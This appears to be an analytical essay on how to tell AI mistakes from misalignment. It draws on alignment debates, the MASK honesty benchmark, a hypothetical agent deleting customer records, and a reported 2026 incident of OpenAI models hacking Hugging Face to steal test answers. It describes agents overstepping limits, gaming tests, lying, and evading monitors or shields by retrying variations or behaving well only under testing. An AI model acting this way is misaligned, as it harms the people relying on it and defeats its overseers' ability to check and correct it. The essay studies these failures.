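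Dai gave two reasons to expect philosophy to lag behind technology. Developers can push an AI hard in science because experiments and simulations show when it has gone wrong, and philosophy has no equivalent check. They will also spend more on technical ability if customers pay more for it. Rohin Shah was less sure that the gap would grow. He noted that an AI can learn from plenty of philosophical writing on the internet, and that humans are only just capable of philosophy, which may leave more room for improvement. But he called his intuitions "extremely fragile and probably wrong".

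The research group Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives further grounds for optimism. Philosophy could progress quickly because it needs no laboratory, and an AI could presumably imitate whatever allows humans to know things about philosophy. Superintelligent systems might also devise ways to produce an AI that is good at philosophy. But philosophy also has no experiments to expose wrong answers, and anyone who devises a way to produce good philosophy has to be able to recognise it, which is itself a philosophical skill.

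Moral errors can be particularly hard to notice because people judge a change in their values by the values they now have. For example, Shah suggested that, over the past few centuries, philosophical progress had improved the world faster than technology had unsettled people's values. He acknowledged that we would think so even if our ancestors' values had been corrupted.

### Wrong arguments from a sincere helper

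Dai compares human values with machine-learning software, which can fail on inputs unlike its training examples, especially inputs designed to fool it. People developed their values in a limited range of situations, so their moral judgement may be unreliable elsewhere. A well-meaning AI could put people in unfamiliar situations by giving them power faster than they can develop morally, or by inventing pleasures more addictive than video games.

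A well-meaning AI could give its operators moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, either at their request or in a sincere attempt to help. Suppose an operator asks for advice on a moral question. The AI drafts a thousand arguments and presents the one it expects her to find most convincing. If it can't tell a sound argument from a persuasive one, it will select for persuasiveness. The AI hasn't lied and has no aim of its own. By Christiano's definition, it has made a mistake because it lacks a skill.

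Once the argument has convinced the operator, she may give harmful instructions based on it, and she will confirm them however often the AI checks with her.

An aligned AI may also fail to protect its operator from manipulation by other people's AIs. A manipulating AI can easily measure whether it has changed someone's mind, but a defending AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and Dai thinks it is unclear how to teach it to do this. It could block all contact with the outside world, but then the operator would learn nothing from others and their moral development would suffer.

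Carlsmith considers manipulation the clearest case in which bad philosophy could do permanent harm. Everyone agrees that brainwashing is wrong, but it is much less clear when emotional rhetoric becomes manipulative. A highly capable AI would constantly face harder versions of this question, because it could predict how people would respond to almost anything it said. It could not always ask them what they considered acceptable, because the situation might be too complicated to explain or there might be no time. The AI might also foresee that one way of putting the question would get a yes and another would get a no, so its choice of wording would determine the answer. The off-switch game avoids this difficulty by assuming that the human's opinion doesn't depend on how the robot asks.

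### Errors about facts, wishes and ethics

Carlsmith mentions whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Suppose a research institute wants an AI to approve only acceptable experiments, and the AI sincerely tries. It could still approve an unacceptable one because it is mistaken about the facts, about what the institute would endorse on reflection, or about ethics itself.

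The AI might make a factual error, such as underestimating how much pain a procedure causes pigs. Greater capability should help, because a better system will know more about pigs and draw better conclusions from their behaviour. Further observations can also show that its estimate was wrong.

The AI might instead be right about the pain but wrong about what the institute's directors would decide if they knew the facts and had thought carefully about them. This is also partly an error of prediction, so a system that understands people better should make it less often. The institute can test the prediction by giving the directors the evidence and arguments and seeing what they conclude. But their conclusion might depend on the order in which they read the arguments, in which case there would be no single conclusion to predict. Better prediction would reveal this but would not show which conclusion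 to act on.

Finally, the AI might be right about both the pain and the directors' considered opinion but, like the directors, give too little weight to the suffering of pigs. This is an error about ethics itself. Errors about decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, are similar, and Carlsmith thinks they could be catastrophic when AIs negotiate or come into conflict. A more capable system may be better at finding contradictions in its views and objections it had overlooked, but its views can be consistent and still wrong.

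Feedback is scarce for errors of this last kind because there is no outcome to observe. Carlsmith compares ethics with forecasting, where it is also hard to judge an argument when someone makes it. But a developer can train a forecaster on short-term predictions and wait to see which come true, and ethics has no equivalent. Researchers can record how moral opinion changes and where people come to agree, but agreement doesn't show that they are right.

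Carlsmith still sees ways to make progress. Developers could collect examples of good philosophical reasoning by people facing real decisions, and could let AIs reflect on their own principles in a contained setting to see where this leads. In the comments, Dai replied that it is unsafe to have a system optimise for human judgements when it can do so better than humans can evaluate the results. He also pointed out that philosophers disagree so much that much of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would have to either impose one tradition on everyone or have their systems somehow reproduce the disagreement. And if AIs lagged in philosophy after overtaking humans at most other things, it might be too late to pause, unless the AIs themselves recognised the problem and its implications.

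Some philosophers deny that ethics has objectively right answers. If they are correct, the AI can't be wrong about ethics itself, only about what people would endorse. Carlsmith leaves this open, so he writes of "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy. Christiano said in his exchange with Dai that the two possibilities were pretty similar in practice, because he already used "what H wants" in an idealised sense. Dai thought the difference could affect what an AI should do. Suppose a user asks for help discovering their true values by some method. If there are moral truths, an AI that understood them could warn the user that the method would lead away from those truths. Otherwise, on Dai's account, it could check only whether the user really wanted to use the method. Christiano's idealised sense reduces this difference, since most people would want a warning about a method they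 would later regret.

Carlsmith also separates the capability to do philosophy in ways humans would endorse from the disposition to do it that way. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the capability by default, though perhaps later than we would like, so he worries more about disposition. If a system could reason in ways its operators would endorse but used some other method, it would be misaligned under OpenAI's ability-based definition, even if it sincerely believed its conclusions.

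Philosophical reasoning can also change what a system is trying to do. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that starts out committed to honesty, decides on reflection that it is misguided or less important than something else, and begins to deceive people. From the outside, the result of this philosophical error would look like any other deception. If the AI deceived its operator for what it took to be the operator's own good, it would be unclear whether the AI was aligned under Christiano's definition.

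### A separate name, and help from the system itself

Christiano agreed that well-meaning systems could damage human values, but he thought this was a different problem from alignment and deserved its own name. He added that his reason for working on alignment first was purely quantitative. He put the chance of solidly superhuman AI within 20 "subjective years" at more than one in three, and guessed that misalignment would then destroy about 20% of the future's value. That gives an expected loss of about 0.3% a year:

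1/3 × 20% / 20 ≈ 0.3%

He estimated that work on how society's values change would be perhaps ten times less cost-effective.

Dai thought the two risks were comparable in size and put each above 20% if superhuman AI arrived in that period. He counted about 20 researchers working full time on the motives of AI systems and, as far as he knew, none on how well-meaning systems might corrupt values. He argued that even if the second risk were only a tenth as large, two researchers should have been working on it. Christiano was happy with a ratio of about ten to one. Both men were estimating by intuition, so their figures explain why they had different priorities but are little evidence of how large either risk is.

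Giving these errors a separate name is useful, but it is no reason to expect them to do less harm. Shah defended the split between motivation and competence partly by saying that incompetence would usually cause less serious harm. But the competence failure Dai describes could be as bad as a takeover.

*The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* lists five ways in which things might still go right:

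- People solve the important philosophical problems in advance and program in the answers.
- They come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
- AIs learn to do philosophy from humans, or from simulations of them.
- Everyone agrees to stop technological progress before colonising space, and humanity spends thousands or millions of years thinking.
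- AIs remain open to correction by their users, and enough users care about getting philosophy right.

Shah was most optimistic about users correcting their AIs. He expected a well-motivated AI to easily realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Dai replied that realising this was easy, "but actually helping seems much harder".

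He also doubted that an AI could keep people's options open without already knowing a good deal about values, because which actions are irreversible depends on what matters. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might think that all our resources should go into stopping the colonisation of space, so even an ordinary day's work could be a permanent loss to them. Shah answered that he meant something closer to preserving the status quo. An AI should ask before doing anything that people would find crazy, much as employees know which decisions need a manager's approval. This rule is sensible in many cases and doesn't require a complete theory of value, but it depends on the judgment of the people giving approval, which a persuasive AI may already have damaged.

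Shah suggested protecting people's judgement by expanding what AIs do only gradually, so that people have time to work out what they want. If an AI could recognise questions that might corrupt its overseer, it could also put them off until the two of them understood corruption better. But Dai pointed out that cautious systems may be at a disadvantage against less cautious ones, and Shah agreed that this would make the problem harder.

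Another precaution is to separate thinking from acting. A comment on the forum post *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* describes an arrangement in which some systems would do philosophical research, others would act strategically for people and institutions, and others would follow instructions as tools. A wrong conclusion would then not lead directly to action, but people would still have to decide which conclusions to trust.

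This depends on operators wanting help with philosophy. Shah was very pessimistic that an AI would provide it if they didn't, so he saw the problem as largely one of persuading people to care. An AI whose operator had no interest in ethics could be perfectly aligned by Christiano's definition and still help the operator do great wrong.

People also make moral errors without AI, and any fast technological progress could outrun their moral understanding. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that it is far from obvious that we should align AIs with human preferences. Some people are sadists, and humanity's moral record is poor enough that an AI aligned with human preferences might cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. So it is unfair to blame an AI for every moral error it shares with its operator, but AI could make the consequences of an old error far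 greater. Dai also thought that developers were partly responsible for the problem, since their systems were likely to speed up technology more than moral thought.

### Paternalism and the deleted folder

Google DeepMind's researchers classify some sincere moral errors as misalignment. One example is a scenario in which a city-planning AI becomes paternalistic. Its training has led it to believe sincerely that a harmful act is good.

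Suppose such a planner closes a district's bars because it believes the residents drink too much. It is trying to benefit them and isn't hiding anything, so a search for lies would find none. Christiano's definition might treat the closure as a moral error by an aligned system if the planner was still trying to do what its operator wanted. Under DeepMind's wider definition, the relevant facts are that the belief came from the system's training and that its designers would not endorse it. An overseer who could see the belief would have rejected the plan.

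One practical argument for DeepMind's classification is that a planner that is sure it knows what is good for people may dismiss their objections as further evidence of their poor judgement. It could then resist correction as strongly as a system with selfish aims, and developers would have to deal with it in much the same way. The disadvantage is that "misalignment" then covers both a system that disregards people's interests and one that misunderstands them.

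The classification also depends on the designers being right. Suppose the planner learned a moral error that was common in its training texts, and its designers believed it too. They would endorse the reason for its action, so the planner would not be misaligned by DeepMind's standard. Nor would it be misaligned by Christiano's definition if the operator shared the error and would keep it on reflection. Both definitions compare the system with people, so a moral error that all those people share doesn't count as misalignment. Dai fears this kind of error most, since nobody would be in a position to correct it.

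In version 5 of the deleted folder, the agent knew that the support team used the customer records but judged that the company would be better off without them. It could have been wrong in any of the three ways:

- It overestimated the chance that attackers would break in, which is an error about the facts.
- It estimated the danger correctly but wrongly thought that the company would agree to the deletion after considering it, which is an error about what its operator would endorse.
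- It knew that the company would object, even on reflection, but believed that protecting the clinics' patients justified overriding it, which may be an error about ethics.

Under Christiano's definition, the agent's alignment depends on whether it expected the company to agree. If it did, it was aligned but mistaken about the danger or about the company's opinion. If it expected the company to object even on reflection, it was misaligned, whether or not it was right about the ethics.

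DeepMind's wider definition depends more on where the agent's belief came from. If a false security bulletin had convinced the agent that attackers were about to strike, the cause lay outside the system and the deletion was a mistake. If training had given it an exaggerated fear of data leaks, or a belief that it should overrule its operators for their own good, the deletion was misalignment. The narrower wording, which requires a system to cause harm knowingly, is harder to apply because the agent knew the records would be gone but may have believed that deleting them did no harm on balance.

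If the agent had asked the engineer first, it would have learned whether she agreed, but its judgment could still have been incorrect. Suppose it had sent her a clear, sincere but badly mistaken argument that keeping the records was wrong, and she had been convinced and told it to go ahead. The agent would then have deferred to its operator, and the company would still have lost the records.

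## Whether greater capability makes incompetence a weaker excuse

Errors about ethics may persist however capable a system becomes, because so little feedback corrects them, but most other mistakes should become rarer. A more capable clean-up agent will look for notes, recognise pointers to working files and guess more accurately what the engineer wants. If it still deletes customer records, it becomes harder to believe that it didn't know or couldn't do better, as with an experienced bookkeeper who keeps making a trainee's mistakes.

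### The argument and its arithmetic

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. When a system fails its operator, it lacked the skill to do what the operator wanted, lacked the knowledge, or was not trying to do it.
2. Skill and knowledge grow with capability.
3. Failures from a lack of skill or knowledge therefore become rarer as systems improve.
4. Failures of will do not become rarer as quickly.
5. Failures of will therefore make up a growing share of the failures that remain.

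The fourth step is easy to leave out, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

Suppose that mistakes cause failure in 20% of an agent's tasks and wrong aims in 1%, and that no task fails for both reasons. Out of 1,000 tasks, 200 fail through a mistake and 10 through a wrong aim, so 1 failure in 21 is an alignment failure. A later version has the same aims but makes mistakes in only 1% of tasks. Now 10 tasks fail for each reason, and 1 failure in 2 is an alignment failure. If m is the rate of mistakes and w the rate of failures from wrong aims:

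share of alignment failures = w / (w + m)

| Change from the earlier version | Mistakes | Wrong aims | Share of failures due to wrong aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1% | 1 in 21 |
| Better skills, same aims | 1% | 1% | 1 in 2 |
| Better skills, and aims improve equally | 1% | 0.05% | 1 in 21 |
| Better skills, worse aims | 1% | 3% | 3 in 4 |
| Better skills, but harder tasks | 20% | 1% | 1 in 21 |

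In the second row, the agent acts on a wrong aim as often as before, but its failures have fallen from 210 to 20 in every 1,000 tasks. When alignment failures make up a larger share of all failures, someone investigating a failure should take a wrong aim more seriously as the explanation, but the larger share doesn't mean that the system has become more dangerous.

### Would a clever machine misread its instructions?

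An older dispute concerned machines so capable that nobody could stop them. Writers on AI risk had imagined such a machine being told to maximise human happiness and then putting everyone on a dopamine drip, or rewiring their brains so that they were happiest sitting in jars. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, called these stories incoherent because the machine has to be clever enough to be unstoppable, yet believe that benevolence might involve forcing people into something violently against their will. He wrote that if a person seriously proposed the jars, most of us would question that person's sanity.

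Loosemore quotes Bill Hibbard's 2006 version of the objection. Hibbard was responding to a story about an AI that learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people and then fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. He pointed out that this AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a smiley face from a human face.

Loosemore argues that the stories depend on a hidden assumption, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, that once the machine has reached a conclusion, no evidence of faulty reasoning can make it reconsider. But a highly intelligent machine, he argues, would know that its abstract concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it has to cut its searches short. Its programmers could tell it that a design error had led it to the dopamine drip, and the story works only if the machine replies, "I don't care." Loosemore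 expects that a machine built on this doctrine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take account of as many constraints as possible.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar case in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book. He calls the scenarios "self-refuting" because intelligence includes interpreting what a speaker means in context and choosing an action that best satisfies conflicting goals. He writes that a robot would respond to "Grab the waiter" by lifting the head waiter over its head only in a television comedy.

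Rob Bensinger had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in 2013. He compared a superintelligent AI to a genie that understands a wish better than the person who makes it. The genie may know what the person meant and still not care. It may even predict that its makers will regret how they made it, without seeing this as a reason to change. Bensinger also argued that programmers must give a system its aims while it is still too simple to understand what they mean, and that they can't ask the finished superintelligence how they should have built it.

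So Bensinger expected the same reply, "I don't care", that Loosemore found absurd. Bensinger's argument is stronger. A machine that knows its reasoning is fallible has a reason to check its beliefs, including its beliefs about how to reach its goal. It has a reason to revise the goal itself only if it treats the goal as an attempt to express what its programmers wanted. Pinker accepts this distinction in the same article, writing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He means that an intelligent machine need not want power, but the same reasoning implies that it need not want to do what people meant.

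Bensinger's argument about timing is weaker for today's language models. Pre-training teaches a model a great deal about what people mean before post-training makes it an assistant, so it can already understand its developers' instructions by then. But the rest of his reply still applies. For example, OpenAI's o3 made a plan that it could recognise as going against the user's intention.

The two sides agree more than the tone of their dispute suggests. Neither thinks a superintelligent machine would put people on a drip because it misunderstood the word "happiness". If such a machine did so, both sides would have to look for the cause in the goals it was built to pursue, as the argument from capability implies.

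### Skill and honesty measured separately

A more capable model can be less helpful. In 2022, OpenAI reported that human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI had trained the smaller model further on human demonstrations and ratings, while GPT-3 by default only continued text. GPT-3 surely had more knowledge and skill, so a lack of either is unlikely to explain the raters' preference. This supports the claim that size alone does not make a system try to help. But it also shows that developers can change what a model tries to do at modest cost, so failures to try can become rarer too. Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that the effect of buggy examples grew with model size likewise came from models without this kind of training.

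Testing whether models become more honest as they grow is harder, because a model that knows more will make fewer false statements even if it is no more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures honesty and accuracy separately. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers first ask a model about the fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Consistent answers count as the model's belief. The model then receives a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, and another language model identifies what it asserted. The benchmark classes the statement as a lie if it differs from the model's belief, and separately records whether that belief is accurate.

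Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Honesty fell as compute increased, with a correlation of −0.60. When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked about its earlier statements, its answers agreed with their verdict in 83.6% of cases, so it could usually recognise its own lies.

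Knowledge grew and honesty didn't, which appears to support the argument directly, though the way the benchmark counts lies may explain part of the fall in honesty. If a model answers the neutral questions inconsistently, the benchmark treats it as having no belief, and a model with no belief can't lie. Larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small model has a belief in half of the examples and lies in 60% of those, while a large one has a belief in 90% and lies in 50% of those. The small model's overall lying rate is 30% and the large model's is 45%, even though the large model lies less often when it has a belief. Greater capability can therefore produce more lies without any change in the system's attitude to honesty.

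A lie in this benchmark is also not always an alignment failure in Christiano's sense. Some prompts ask for text that would deceive a third party, and a model that writes it is doing what the user wants, though it may be failing its developer or the people who read the text.

An update, *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, added seven newer models. Accuracy still rose with computing power, and most of the new models followed the earlier trend for honesty. But two were substantially more honest than the trend predicted, and both were at or near the top for accuracy. The update was a preview and gave no detailed figures. If the result holds up, it is evidence against the idea that honesty must fall as models grow, and it fits the view of Ren and colleagues that honesty depends on developers' design decisions and fine-tuning.

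### Did the models do what they were asked?

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. Experts agreed on the outline of what happened but disagreed about how to classify it.

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, denied in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that the system had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that it had basically cheated. *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar view from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who said the models had followed their goal in an unexpected way but had not deviated from it. He worries more about a model that pretends to pursue its assigned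 goal while pursuing another, and he saw no sign of that here.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended. In his view, hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

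Much of this disagreement is about what the task was. If the task was to produce the right answers, the models stuck to it. But OpenAI set the test to find out how well its models could exploit particular weaknesses, and stolen answers would make the measurement useless. A model trying to do what OpenAI wanted would have had no reason to steal them. Under Christiano's definition, the break-in was therefore an alignment failure unless the models believed that OpenAI would accept the answers however the models got them.

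Some of the agents evidently had doubts. According to OpenAI, one agent wrote in its reasoning that the action was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly outside the intended scope, then went back to looking for a solution. That puts it somewhere between version 3 of the deleted folder, where the agent suspected that it should not go ahead, and version 4, where it knew. The agent's capability also weakens the excuse of incompetence, because a system that can break into a well-run company's servers can usually work out that both the company and its own operator would object.

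Yet incompetence also played a large part. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. An agent that could have solved its task honestly would have had little reason to look for the answer elsewhere.

Many of the agents were also wrong about how OpenAI would score them. Most already had the correct answer through cheating, but they believed the scoring would check how they had found it, so some kept working on the break-in for days. OpenAI's version of the scoring didn't check this, so the extra effort gained them nothing. The agents had the wrong aim and pursued it based on a mistaken belief.

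The argument from capability starts by treating lack of skill, lack of knowledge and lack of will as alternative explanations, and its arithmetic works only if each failure has a single cause. In the break-in, a lack of skill made cheating attractive and a false belief prolonged it. Better skills might have prevented the episode without improving the models' aims. OpenAI had also reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test, so the incident is weaker evidence about the models it releases to the public.

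### Why mistakes keep coming back

The second step, that skill and knowledge grow with capability, is true of any fixed set of tasks. But people give a better system harder and longer tasks. Greenblatt, for example, would presumably push newer models to the limit of their abilities, as he did with older ones.

Longer tasks can cancel out a large improvement in an agent's reliability. Suppose an agent makes a serious slip in one step out of 1,000, and a task takes 1,000 steps. The chance that it finishes without a slip is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so about 63% of its runs contain at least one. A later agent slips only once in 10,000 steps, but its users now trust it with tasks of 10,000 steps, so about 63% of its runs still contain a slip. Incompetence is then as strong an excuse as before for a slip somewhere in a run, though it is ten times weaker for a slip at any particular step.

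Ability is also uneven, so success at one difficult task is poor evidence that a system could have done another. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests, Claude Fable 5 scored about 93% on graduate-level science questions, with an older Claude model answering the questions it refused. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of work as an agent, Fable 5 passed only about 23% of the tasks it answered itself. Someone who judged its ability by the first score alone might suspect it of holding back on the second test.

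Some failures in the same tests were refusals, which came from unwillingness to answer but not from a wrong aim. The science score fell to about 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. Safeguards built in by Anthropic caused these refusals, so the model was doing what its developer wanted, even when a user with a harmless question got no answer. A failure that isn't explained by a lack of skill or knowledge may therefore be a deliberate restriction by the developer. Calling such a failure misalignment requires specifying whose wishes the system failed to serve.

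On long tasks, a system can also lose track of something it understood at the start, and Hägele and colleagues found that its errors tend to become more random. A more capable system may keep track of its instructions for longer, but if its tasks also get longer, it can still lose track of them before it finishes.

A model can also fail to recall a fact it has stored, as Calderon and colleagues found with leading models. Such failures don't fit the first step of the argument well, because the model has the knowledge and shows no sign of being unwilling to give the answer. The first step still holds if recall counts as a skill, but then we can no longer safely assume that a system with the relevant knowledge must have failed through lack of will.

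The rate of wrong aims is the least certain number in the calculation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that recent leading models show "far higher rates of misalignment than previous models" and are more likely to cheat, lie and scheme to reach a goal. OpenAI found that sophisticated cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. If this pattern is general, the share of alignment failures will grow faster than the argument implies.

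But observed cheating can become more common because models are more skilled, even if their aims are no worse. An agent needs skill to find and exploit a flaw in a test. An earlier model with the same disposition might have tried, failed and handed in a wrong answer, which would have looked like an ordinary mistake. Greater capability can therefore shift failures from the competence category to the alignment category by making an existing aim effective.

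Because ability is uneven, an investigator should compare a failure with the system's record on similar tasks, not with its general level of capability. Suppose the booking company sets up 1,000 practice clean-ups in which a note says that one folder is in use. Nothing rewards the agent for deleting that folder. If the agent deletes it in 200 of the runs, it is bad at finding or heeding notes, and the loss of the real records probably has the same cause. Suppose instead that the agent deletes the folder only once, but does so in 50 of another 1,000 runs with the script from version 4 in place. At the earlier rate, a lack of skill would explain about one of those 50 deletions. The other 49 need another explanation, though the agent may still have believed that the script reflected what the company wanted.

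## Whether the two kinds of failure need different remedies

The booking company could use the practice clean-ups to find out what to fix. If the agent often deletes the folder when it has nothing to gain, the company needs an agent that is better at finding and following notes. If it deletes the folder mainly when the script rewards deletion, improving those skills won't help. Google DeepMind's researchers similarly separate mistakes from misalignment because they expect a system that works against its operators to need different measures from one that gets things wrong.

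### Safety engineering without an adversary

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that standard safety engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and that it should work about as well on AI mistakes because nobody is trying to defeat the precautions.

Mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, so the first remedy is to make systems more capable. Missing information needs a different fix. Doctors often share important facts in conversation, so even a very capable AI may make a poor decision if it sees only the digital records. For extra assurance, developers can keep AI out of situations where a few wrong actions could be catastrophic, or release it in stages with gradually rising stakes. They can also add a *shield*, a separate system that checks each action before it takes effect. One AI that controlled data centre cooling had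 a shield to keep it within safe operating limits.

DeepMind's researchers use "severe harm" to mean harm to humanity on a significant scale, so a burnt-out transmission line doesn't count. They find it relatively implausible that a mistake alone could cause severe harm, with two main exceptions. An AI might develop a dangerous technology without realising what the technology could do, or armed forces under competitive pressure might use AI despite the risks. In other cases, defences against attackers should also protect against mistakes.

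Testing and shields that work against random mistakes can fail against deliberate misbehavior. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error at random in one task out of 1,000. It has only about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of getting through 3,000 test tasks without one, so a clean record is good evidence that the true rate is lower. But an agent that misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it may pass all 3,000 tasks every time. Suppose also that a shield misses 1% of dangerous commands. It will stop most careless ones, but an agent that wants to get past it can try 100 variations. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

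Staged release can even help a misaligned system. DeepMind's researchers describe a coding AI that earns its reward when developers deploy its code. It learns to get code deployed rather than to write good code, and it takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Because its record looks good, the developers give it more permissions and less oversight. It then deploys a change that lets it skip review, and a more capable version would do all of this better.

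Misalignment is also harder to repair. When a test exposes a mistake, developers can usually train the system on the correct answer. If they train a misaligned system against the monitor that caught it, the system may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. The researchers therefore also recommend treating the AI as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring what it does, in case training fails.

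This argument is strongest for systems that resist. The biased loan-scoring program, which DeepMind also counts as misaligned, does not react to an audit. The developer can find the bias by testing, much as they would find an arithmetic error, then correct it and test again. The researchers are also unsure how often training will produce a system that resists. They rate the chance that training leads to undesirable long-term goals as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

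### Are AI mistakes like human mistakes?

Organisations deal with human error partly by getting second opinions, which work best when people make different mistakes. AI systems are less independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people. If forecasters are equally accurate and their errors average out to zero, the average of three forecasts has this share of the squared error of one:

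(1 + 2r) / 3

When the correlation r between people's errors is 0.2, consulting two more people cuts the error by 53%, but when r between models' errors is 0.77, consulting two more models cuts it by only 15%. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the benchmark questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises. An AI used to check another AI may therefore approve the mistakes it should catch, and this may get worse as models improve.

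Greater capability has not made agents much more reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that the newer ones were substantially more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Its reliability score combined consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, and how well a model's confidence matched its results. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke fewer rules and judged their own chances of success better, perhaps because developers had trained them to. These results are a reason to work on reliability directly instead of waiting for more capable models. The paper also points out that even a perfectly reliable agent could pursue the wrong goal.

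### Systems that don't work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that much writing about AI risk assumes the systems work. People who fear misalignment, they say, assume that developers can get a system to carry out any clearly stated objective, and that the hard part is choosing the right one. They reviewed 283 reported cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had done harm.

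In Michigan, a system called MIDAS falsely flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud, and one of the people flagged had to file for bankruptcy. Idaho used a formula to limit Medicaid support for people with disabilities. The formula's makers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors, and the officials who reviewed appeals felt unable to question its results.

Raji and colleagues show how much harm DeepMind's estimate leaves out, but they do not refute it, because neither case would count as severe by DeepMind's standard. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) has since listed "product functionality issues" as a separate risk.

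Raji and colleagues also called the fear of losing control of an intelligent machine "extremely premature". That is harder to maintain now that OpenAI's models have broken into another company's systems, but their argument about remedies still holds. Once people see a harmful system as a product that doesn't work, they can use existing law against it without establishing what the system was trying to do. The US Federal Trade Commission can act on a misleading claim about a product without showing that anyone intended to deceive. Buyers can sue under warranty law if goods are unfit for their ordinary purpose. Product liability was less certain, since as of 2022 no case over defective software had led to a product liability verdict.

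Greater capability is not always the remedy for a product that doesn't work. For example, some companies and researchers have tried to infer criminality from people's faces. No model can do this, however capable, because a face does not contain the information, so the remedy is to stop using such systems.

### Convincing research that is wrong

John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) argues that a mistake could also be fatal. Wentworth imagines a laboratory that asks an early AI, roughly as capable as a human, to work out how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces "slop", research that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The laboratory can't test the research without building the superintelligence, which could kill everyone if the research is wrong. The laboratory believes it has solved the problem and goes ahead. This could happen without the AI deceiving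 anyone on purpose, so a tool that correctly showed it was not scheming would not show that its research was right.

Wentworth considers this a more likely route to disaster than deliberate deception by an early AI. He offers argument rather than data, so his view is weak evidence about the odds. His example arguably fits DeepMind's exception for new technologies, but it suggests the exception matters, because DeepMind's own strategy may have AI do more AI safety work. *superintelligent ai will make mistakes* adds that no existing knowledge can help even a superintelligence when it attempts something radically new.

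If the danger is bad research, better AI seems the obvious remedy. Abram Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) argues that training favours convincing answers over correct ones, and that safety researchers should therefore help build systems that know the limits of their knowledge and correct their own errors, even though many people would call this capability work.

One commenter replied that slop is simply what a weak AI produces. If safety researchers only needed better AI, they could wait six months for it, but dangerous capabilities would advance just as fast in the meantime. Demski answered that an AI can quickly test whether a proposed improvement has the intended immediate effect, but not its later consequences. It may therefore become good at making AI more powerful while remaining poor at making it safe. If so, general capability is not enough, and developers need better ways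 to check answers whose consequences appear late. They need the same checks to stop training from rewarding deception, so this remedy serves both kinds of failure.

### One fault behind both kinds of failure

A developer's mistake can create a misaligned system. Ihor Kendiukhov's *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) recounts how a programming change at OpenAI reversed the sign of a reward. Human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The remedy was ordinary software engineering, even though the model's behaviour was the opposite of what its developers wanted.

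One wrong reward can also lead to both kinds of failure. Suppose training rewarded the clean-up agent for each folder it deleted that had "test" in its name. One version of the agent might mistakenly conclude that the company wants all such folders gone. Another might be misaligned and care only about how many it deletes. The developer may prevent both failures by training a new agent on tasks that include folders people use and penalising it for deleting them.

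An engineer might call this a flaw in the specification, the description of what a product should do. Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization can both be seen as flaws of this kind. Systematic testing would try every combination of a folder's name and its use, including a folder named "test" that people rely on.

This approach works less well on an agent that already has the wrong aim, because the agent may learn to spare the folder only when it recognises a test. Nobody can list every relevant situation in advance. Removing ordinary faults still helps with the harder cases, because any strange behaviour that remains has fewer innocent explanations.

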